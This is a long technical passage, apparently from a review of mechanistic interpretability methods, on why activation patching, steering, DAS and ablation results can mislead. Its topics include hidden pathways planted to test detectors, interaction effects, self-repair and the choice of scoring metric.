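Grant and colleagues measured how often patched states depart from natural ones. They tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and a variant of DAS. For all three methods, the distribution of altered states differed from the distribution of natural states more than two sets of natural states differed from each other.

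They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because some divergence is harmless. A change has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights map it to zero. A change may also leave the activation on the same side of a decision boundary. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of the state.

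Divergence is *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units sum to more than zero. Each class has two kinds of natural state. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a class B state should turn that state into class A.

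| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, so a researcher who counted successes would score them the same. But the first works entirely through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input, while the second activates a unit that class A inputs also use.

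A hidden pathway can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class and an extra input from the context. In ordinary runs, no value of that input below 1 produces the third class, but after the first patch any value above 0.75 does. The patch can therefore look safe in the context tested but change the answer in another, and nobody can test every context.

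Whether a given divergence is harmful depends on the claim, and Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for classifying it. They instead added a penalty to DAS that pulls patched states towards natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. The penalty does not distinguish harmless from harmful divergence, so it reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

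Some interventions are so large that they almost certainly cause divergence. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied steering vectors in two settings, one with a Qwen model and one with Llama. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change between the two conditions, while vectors of natural length had little effect.

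A patch that makes only a small change can also be misleading. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching along a direction never moves the hidden state further than patching the whole state would. In the three-unit network, whole-state patching moves the hidden state by (4, 0, 4), a distance of 5.7, while the illusory patch moves it only 2.8.

### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason, so there are no known cases against which to check a detector of such patches. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

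The two main tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Every intervention replaced the residual stream at one layer and position, and the planted pathways were in a later MLP layer.

Each planted unit watches one direction $u$ in the input $x$ to that later layer:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. If that maximum is 2.0 and the threshold is 2.1, the unit is inactive on every benchmark prompt, but a patch that raises $u \cdot x$ to 2.6 activates it at a strength of 0.5. Half of the units in each configuration push towards the answer that the experimenter would expect or, in some cases, towards one of the two answers chosen at random. The rest push in random directions.

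The pathways came in four families, which differ in how they reach the output.

| Family | How the pathway affects the output |
|---|---|
| Silent | New units write to the residual stream directly |
| Hijack | The units drive one existing neuron |
| Distributed | The units drive 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | The units drive 128 existing neurons, none of which leaves its natural range |

In the first three families, some individual units take values they would not naturally take, so Liu and Chen call these pathways *unit-visible*. In the in-range family, each neuron's value looks normal and only the combination is unnatural.

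Switching the pathways off shows which patches depended on them. A *wrong-mechanism success* is a patch that produces the expected answer only when the pathways are on.

### Why distance from natural states is a poor guide

Liu and Chen tried to detect wrong-mechanism successes by measuring how far patched states are from natural ones. They tried two measures, the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural state and its distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 natural states nearest to it. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to score how well each measure separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones.

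On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. So successes that relied on planted pathways were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. This result may partly reflect their design, since the thresholds are less than one standard deviation above the natural maximum. A pathway that needed a more extreme state to activate might be easier to detect by distance.

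Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, did better in some cases and worse in others, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82. The *reward-lens* library uses this distance to flag suspicious patches, and classifies a flagged patch as pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. Liu and Chen did not test that combined rule, but it would never flag a patch that reaches a hidden pathway from an ordinary-looking state.

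Their own test looks downstream. For every MLP neuron after the patch, at the final token, they record its range in natural runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the patched run while clamping each neuron to that range. If the patch relied on abnormal activity, some or all of its effect should disappear:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |\text{LD}|}$$

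HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution, and LD is the logit difference between the two answers. Suppose a patch produces an LD of 4 in favour of the new answer, clamping reduces it to −1, and the median natural LD is also 4. HPC is then (4 − (−1))/4 = 1.25, so abnormal activity contributed more than a typical natural LD.

The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on unit-visible pathways in all four models. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because clamping disrupts exactly these pathways. For the silent family, clamping is nearly the same as switching the pathway off, and Liu and Chen treat the result there only as a sanity check.

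In-range pathways are harder to detect, and none of the detectors Liu and Chen tested finds them reliably. Clamping still scored 0.94 for agreement in GPT-2 small, but its other scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.70. When they moved each layer's activity towards combinations found in similar natural runs before clamping it, the scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but the gender scores were only 0.57 in GPT-2 small and 0.48 in Qwen.

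### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with unit-visible pathways, those pathways supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81–100% of its successes on the gender task. DAS succeeded on 70–91% of examples in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, so judged by its usual score, it would have seemed to explain well how they represent gender.

On the agreement task, the planted share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 small but 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 small to the model's own strong signal for number. The share on the gender task was also much lower with in-range pathways, at 6–25%. DAS therefore does not always use the shortcut, but its success rate cannot be used to tell when it does.

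Patching in the residual stream did not prevent this. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there because no earlier component can bypass the patch, but the planted pathways come after it.

Liu and Chen also ran a *restricted* version of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found or the 32 directions along which natural states vary most. This restriction excluded the main signal, so any success is suspect. On the gender task, restricted DAS still succeeded on 8–26% of examples with unit-visible pathways, and 76–100% of those successes ran mainly through the pathways.

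In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural downstream activity mostly fixed unrestricted DAS. On the gender task, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on unit-visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not fix restricted DAS, whose remaining successes still relied mostly on those pathways.

### Unmodified models

The planted pathways show only what can happen. To measure how often it happens, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways and counted the successful patches with an HPC above 1. For whole-state patching, average differences and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successful patches in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen.

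Restricted DAS gave equally clean results in Pythia-6.9B. When Liu and Chen excluded only two directions, the top direction of variation and the one DAS had found, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, never with an HPC above 1. The most likely explanation is that the model's genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

Qwen was the exception. On agreement, 49 of 154 successes had an HPC above 1 with the top direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with the top four excluded, about 30% in both cases. On gender, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases occurred at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had gone outside their usual range, not normally silent ones.

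Restricted DAS succeeded on 6% of agreement examples in Qwen, so the suspicious cases are about 2% of all attempts. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot confirm that the model reached the answer by a route it doesn't normally use. Later layers may also react to the clamping, which would make HPC too high.

The low figures for ordinary interventions are reassuring only about unit-visible hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways were unit-visible, but at most 2.6% when they were in-range. If unmodified models contain in-range pathways, the test would almost certainly have missed them. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it cannot detect a pathway that runs through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, it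 covered only every second MLP layer.

The results also do not settle the dispute between Makelov and Wu, because Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions. The direction that Makelov and colleagues called illusory was in an MLP's hidden units.

A patch can mislead even without a dormant pathway. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a model that chooses between "is" and "are" by the subject's number and also happens to represent the subject's gender. The researcher in their example has the absurd hypothesis that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

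Suppose the first number in a model's state is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the second is −2 for a singular subject and 2 for a plural one. The model writes a plural verb only when the second number is positive. The state is (−3, −2) for "The man" and (3, −2) for "The woman". If a researcher patches from "The woman" into "The man" along the direction (1, 1), the state becomes (0, 1), and the model writes "are". The patch appears to confirm the hypothesis that gender affects the verb, although it has no effect in ordinary runs.

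Makelov's example combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Here, the model uses the direction that changes the verb all the time. Sutter and colleagues found such *parasite features* in real models, on subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition, using a version of DAS slightly more flexible than the usual rotation. The clamping test would probably miss many of them, because the later layers can process the patched number signal much as they would the signal from any plural subject.

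## Whether a measured effect belongs to the patched component

A patch can work entirely through a network's usual mechanism and still give a misleading figure for how much the patched component contributes. Suppose that two components with values $a$ and $b$ produce the output

$$y = a + b + ab$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0, raising $a$ to 1 raises $y$ from 0 to 1. If both are 1, lowering $a$ to 0 lowers $y$ from 3 to 1, a drop of 2. Both measurements are correct, and they differ because of the term $ab$, an *interaction*, which depends on both components and so belongs to neither alone. Lowering $b$ to 0 when both are 1 also lowers $y$ by 2, so the two drops add up to 4, although the output was only 3.

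The AND and OR circuits that Heimersheim and Nanda used to compare noising with denoising are extreme cases of this. AND is $y = ab$, which has only an interaction term. OR is $y = a + b - ab$, where the interaction term is negative because each component makes the other redundant.

### The interaction inside a patching result

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what this means for transformers. Let $Y(p, m)$ be the output on prompt $p$ when one component takes its value from prompt $m$, and let $c$ and $k$ stand for the clean and corrupted prompts. Then

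$$\text{NIE} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,k), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(k,c) - Y(k,k), \qquad \text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE}$$

Noising measures the *natural indirect effect* (NIE), a term from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect* (PIE). The interaction is the NIE minus the PIE. In the example above, the NIE of $a$ is 2, its PIE is 1 and the interaction is 1.

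This problem can affect any component in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around it. A patched run therefore combines the component's value from one prompt with the surrounding activations from another, and later layers respond to the combination.

By Vaidyanathan and colleagues' definitions, a denoising study measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which does not include the interaction. Their claim that the interaction has been present in every activation patching study is therefore too strong. Their terminology also differs from that of Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect and used that name for what they call the PIE.

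The interaction is not always large. It can't exceed the product of three quantities:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \kappa$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\kappa$ is the greatest curvature of the rest of the network over the states involved. If $a$ and $b$ rise from 0 to only 0.1 in the example, the NIE is 0.11 and the PIE is 0.10, so the interaction falls from the size of the PIE to a tenth of it. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if later layers only add the two effects.

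The experiments follow this pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE and measured the correlation between the two rankings (1 means perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, and 0.919 on IOI when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. It fell to 0.509 on IOI when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names. For GPT-2 medium, the correlation in that last condition was 0.15.

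In 99 of 129 models compiled with Tracr, the interaction was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs, so a method that performs well on compiled models may still fail on trained ones.

The table shows scores for some heads in the IOI circuit. Each score is the change in the logit difference, averaged over 1,000 pairs of one ordinary prompt and one three-name prompt.

| Head | Class | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | Interaction |
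|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run helps more than restoring any other head, but removing it from a clean run reduces performance by only 0.29, because the rest of the network makes up for most of the loss. Removing head 9.6 even improves the answer. By contrast, heads 8.6 and 5.5 matter in a clean run, but restoring either one alone in a three-name run does not help. The three-name prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so a signal about which name to avoid is not useful there.

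### Why the obvious remedies fail

Ranking heads by PIE alone avoids the interaction, but in the IOI circuit it drops eight of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads from the top 26. Ranking by NIE keeps all nine, but it moves the four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

Using more similar prompts shrinks the interaction but also changes what the experiment tests. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, none of the four Induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising, not even head 5.5, which ranks second with three-name prompts. Both the original and the swapped prompt repeat a name, so the output of a head that only signals the repetition changes little between them.

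Patching several heads together introduces interactions between them. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The discrepancy comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit, because ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit is already ablated. The contribution of those heads therefore depends on the state of the circuit, and the circuit's faithfulness score describes their contribution only when the circuit is intact.

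Nobody can test every combination of 144 heads, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest reporting the interaction as a finding in its own right. A large value indicates that a head's importance depends on the prompt and on other heads. The sign is less informative about the mechanism, since S-Inhibition heads, which help the model, and Negative Name Movers, which hurt it, both have positive interactions. The PIE also varied a lot across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads.

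### What patching one component at a time cannot detect

Researchers often reuse a measured effect when they describe the rest of a circuit. If patching head B moves the logit difference by 0.5, they may assume that it would have the same effect after they changed head A in an earlier layer. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching the heads one at a time generally can't test this assumption.

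Suppose that B normally copies A, so $b = a$, and that both values are 0 in the clean run. The output is $a + b$ under one hypothesis and $a + b + a(b - a)$ under a rival hypothesis.

| Intervention | State $(a, b)$ | $a + b$ | $a + b + a(b-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Patch B | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 |
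| Patch both | (2, 3) | 5 | 7 |

The hypotheses predict the same results in the first three rows, and would for any other values of the same patches, because the extra term is zero whenever $a = 0$ or $b = a$. After A has changed, however, moving B from 0 to 3 still adds 3 under the first hypothesis but adds 9 under the second.

The last two rows are the interventions that single-component patching omits. Kadu and colleagues combine them with two ordinary runs in a *transport contrast*:

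$$T_C = Y(\text{both patched}) - Y(\text{A patched, B clean}) - Y(\text{B patched}) + Y(\text{neither})$$

This is 0 for the first hypothesis and 7 − (−2) − 3 + 0 = 6 for the second. It is 0 at every tested state exactly when B has its measured effect at all of them.

How much can go undetected depends on how one component feeds the next. If the connection is linear, as here, and the hypotheses are polynomials of degree 3 or less, two components give ten independent terms. Patching the two components separately determines only seven combinations of these terms, which leaves 30.0% of the dimensions untested. With five components, the untested share rises to 71.4%. If the connection is a normalisation step, only terms of degree 5 or more can go undetected, and if it is a softmax, none can.

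Real networks follow these idealised connections only approximately, which helps single-component patching. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, it never missed any cubic term completely, because the recomputed values scattered around the line. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues patched both components. They devised this analysis after inspecting the data, and it concerns how easily an interaction would show up, not whether the networks have one.

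Kadu and colleagues looked for an interaction between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers in GPT-2 small, and found very little. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size. That figure averages over many states, and the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction in all eight sentence templates. It also tested heads with no known role in IOI for comparison, but most of the contrasts for those heads were too close to numerical noise to support a conclusion. They therefore treat the whole result as exploratory.

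The large interaction of head 9.9 in the earlier table does not contradict this, because that experiment changed the whole prompt and let the network respond freely. This experiment changed one earlier head and forced the Name Mover's output to a chosen value. S-Inhibition heads are thought to influence Name Movers mainly by changing where they attend, and forcing the output excludes that influence. The result shows only that the effects of the two outputs nearly add up when both are fixed. Data from single patches could not have established even this, since a cubic model fitted to those data predicted the contrasts with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero.

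### Self-repair

The Backup Name Movers are the best-known case of *self-repair*, in which later parts of a network compensate for an ablated one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family while it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt everything downstream.

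In one of their examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain these changes.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and general text. They define self-repair as

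$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found it in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the ablation left the model better off.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalization and requires no other head or neuron to respond. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 10, the head directly supplies 0.5 of it, and the ablation scales up the remaining contributions by 2%. The logit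 becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and have less to cancel when the head is ablated.

More recent work disagrees about whether the compensating parts are dormant beforehand. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as backups that ablation activates. On IOI, removing the eight Backup Name Movers along with the three Name Movers did 1.9 times the damage expected from the heads' separate effects. The paper also proves that no score computed for one component at a time in the intact model is guaranteed to find such backups, because a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until ablation removes the part it backs up.

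Their remedy is to ablate each head with and without the Name Movers present, and rank the heads by how much larger the effect is without them. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the same Name Movers. The method also requires the researcher to know which heads to remove first.

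Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account, some later components always push against an earlier one, and ablation merely removes what they were pushing against. They varied the earlier component's signal by a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is its ordinary strength, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed a straight line:

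$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the component contributes −1.5 in an ordinary run and 0.5 once the signal is gone. A researcher who compared only those two runs might conclude that the component had started to help in response to the damage. If a component did switch on in response, its contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then rise.

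Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative in 52. Lines fitted at three doses predicted responses at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. Corrections also seem to be common without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a form of correction between layers that occurs several times on nearly every token.

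This is good evidence for a gradual response in the components tested, but it may not extend to others, because Ahmad and colleagues chose these 81 components for weights that link them to words for true and false. A component that looks like a dormant backup can also fit the law. If $\text{own}_r$ is 2 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the component contributes 0 in an ordinary run and 2 after the ablation.

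The Backup Name Movers do not all respond in the same way when the Name Movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the removal raised the NIE of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and turned head 11.2 from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). But three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers had about the same effect with or without the Name Movers.

### Learned directions that exceed the whole state

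Self-repair usually makes a component look less important than its direct effect suggests. Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that DAS can produce the opposite error. They use whole-state patching as their reference because it involves no training. Patching the last state before the output this way has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. They call this the total effect, $T$.

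If a researcher splits a state into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole state. If patching the whole state has an effect of $T$ and patching one part has an effect of $3T$, then patching the remainder must have an effect of about $-2T$. The part's larger effect does not mean that it isolates the concept more cleanly.

Suppose that switching prompts changes a two-number state by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and that the output rises by 1 for each unit of either number, so its gradient is $w = (1, 1)$. Patching along a direction $d$ has the effect

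$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Patching the whole state gives $w \cdot \Delta = 1$. Patching only along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, about (0.92, 0.38), gives 1.21, and patching only along the direction at right angles to it gives −0.21. The learned part has a larger effect than the whole state because patching it raises the state's second coordinate by 0.35, which changing the prompt never does. The remainder would cancel this increase, but the patch leaves the remainder out.

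The effect of patching the best direction exceeds that of patching the whole state by more as the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ grows. The excess is 21% at 45 degrees, the angle in this example, and at about 78 degrees the best direction has three times the effect of the whole state. In real models, the median angle was 79.7 degrees on tasks with two possible answers.

The training objective determines whether DAS takes advantage of this. Its usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer. Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, the median effect of the directions it produced ranged from $1.64T$ to $3.00T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz then started from the same initial directions but penalised the squared difference between each patch's effect and the total effect for that pair of prompts. The effects of the resulting directions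 differed from $T$ by a median of 3.0%.

The second result shows that a researcher can measure a very different effect in the same network with the same method by changing what the method optimises. It does not show that those directions are the right ones, because the method reached $T$ by optimising for it.

In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Much of the excess arose because the DAS intervention made later positions attend more to the patched one. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights at their original values, 58% of the total excess disappeared.

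They propose a check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, whichever gives the larger effect.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of that figure, and attribute any excess to the direction that the objective selected.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that location.

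They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention frozen. The table shows the results of the check on a small Qwen model, where the prompt is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and the possible answers are "great" and "terrible". Effects are in multiples of $T$.

| Patched location | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
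| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | None | 0.01 |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

From the DAS column alone, "cherished" at layer 10 looks much more important than "sweet" at layer 2. Whole-state patching gives the reverse order.

The check matters for published rankings. On CausalGym, a benchmark that scores methods by the size of their effects, the median DAS score is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. The check applies less directly to MIB, where patching the whole vector scores badly partly because it also transfers other variables.

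A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the effect belongs to the patched direction either. In Makelov's toy network, patching an illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. The result of whole-state patching can also include an interaction, as with any other patch, because it measures what a location passes on in one particular combination of prompts.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

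DAS can only rotate a state before swapping coordinates, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. Some concepts may not be stored that way, so a researcher might want a more flexible mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the mapping, a perfect match is always available. If a network solves a task, every algorithm for that task can be aligned with it, under five conditions:

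- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The construction relies mainly on the second condition. If a state identifies the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated mapping can translate it into the intermediate values the algorithm would have had. After a swap, the mapping can select a state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third condition ensures that such a state exists. This works even if the network never computes the algorithm's intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not establish that anyone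 could learn the mapping from a limited set of examples.

They were able to learn such a mapping in practice. They trained flexible, reversible mappings on Pythia models for indirect object identification (IOI), using an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task and so do not meet the fifth condition. A researcher who looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that an untrained network can identify indirect objects.

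The claim regains some content under an assumption about how the network stores information, such as that it does so linearly. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. They find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings. Linearity is also not sufficient, since linear methods produced both the inflated DAS effects and the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP with random weights.

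Researchers can also report how accuracy depends on the complexity of the mapping. A match that requires eight layers of extra computation is weaker evidence than one that requires only a rotation, although nobody has established how to weigh complexity against accuracy.

Testing on new inputs is more decisive. The flexible mappings for IOI failed when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in training. They had learned to handle particular names, whereas an algorithm based on name order should work for any names.

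## What counts as a response, and as an explanation of it

Even when an effect is clearly due to one component, the behaviour a researcher measures can suggest a wrong account of what that component does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The simulation had 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand the design completely. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours, disabled one transistor at a time, and checked whether each game still started.

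Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games, and some of these transistors seemed necessary for just one.

Calling one of these "a Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, such as part of an addition. Suppose that one transistor handles a carry in the processor's adder, and that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry while it starts. Disabling the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that needed the same carry. Someone could predict this from knowing that the transistor handles a carry, but not from knowing only that disabling it stops Donkey Kong.

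The choice of response also affects which transistors seem unimportant, because a fault that appeared only later in a game would have counted as no effect. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Their suggestion is much like the advice to explore a language model with pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

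### Logit difference, probability, accuracy and KL divergence

Many experiments on language models score only the next word, but there are several ways to score it. If there are only two possible answers, the probability of the right one depends on the logit difference (LD) alone:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{LD}}}$$

Raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 4 to 5 moves the probability from 0.982 to 0.993. A component that adds 1 to the logit difference therefore looks equally important in both cases if the metric is logit difference, but about 20 times as important in the first case if the metric is probability.

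When there are more than two possible words, an ablation can change some metrics and leave others unchanged. Suppose a model chooses between four words, with logits of 4 for "Mary", 1 for "John", 3 for "the" and 1 for "a". The table shows the effects that three ablations would have. *KL divergence* measures how far the new probabilities $Q$ are from the original ones $P$, by adding up $P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$ over all words $w$. It is zero only if the probabilities are unchanged.

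| Effect of the ablation | Logit difference, Mary − John | Probability of "Mary" | Most likely word | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.68 | Mary | 0 |
| Lowers both names by 2 | 3 | 0.24 | the | 0.47 |
| Raises "John" by 2 | 1 | 0.56 | Mary | 0.13 |
| Swaps the logits of "the" and "a" | 3 | 0.68 | Mary | 0.43 |

The logit difference stays the same when the logits of both names fall by the same amount, although the model no longer predicts a name. Accuracy records only whether "Mary" is the most likely word, so it does not reflect the rise of "John". It can also exaggerate a tiny change that reverses a close decision. KL divergence detects all three changes, but gives the swap of "the" and "a" nearly the same score as the loss of both names. It also does not show whether an ablation helped or hurt, since any change to the original probabilities makes it positive.

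Zhang and Nanda found that using probability as the metric can miss heads that work against the correct answer. In the corrupted runs of their main IOI experiment, the model gave the correct name from the original prompt an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head could not lower the average by more than that. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected as harmful. Negative Name Mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so probability missed it, but logit difference and KL divergence both detected it. When the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, the starting probability was about 0.0005, and probability missed both Negative Name Movers, which logit difference still detected.

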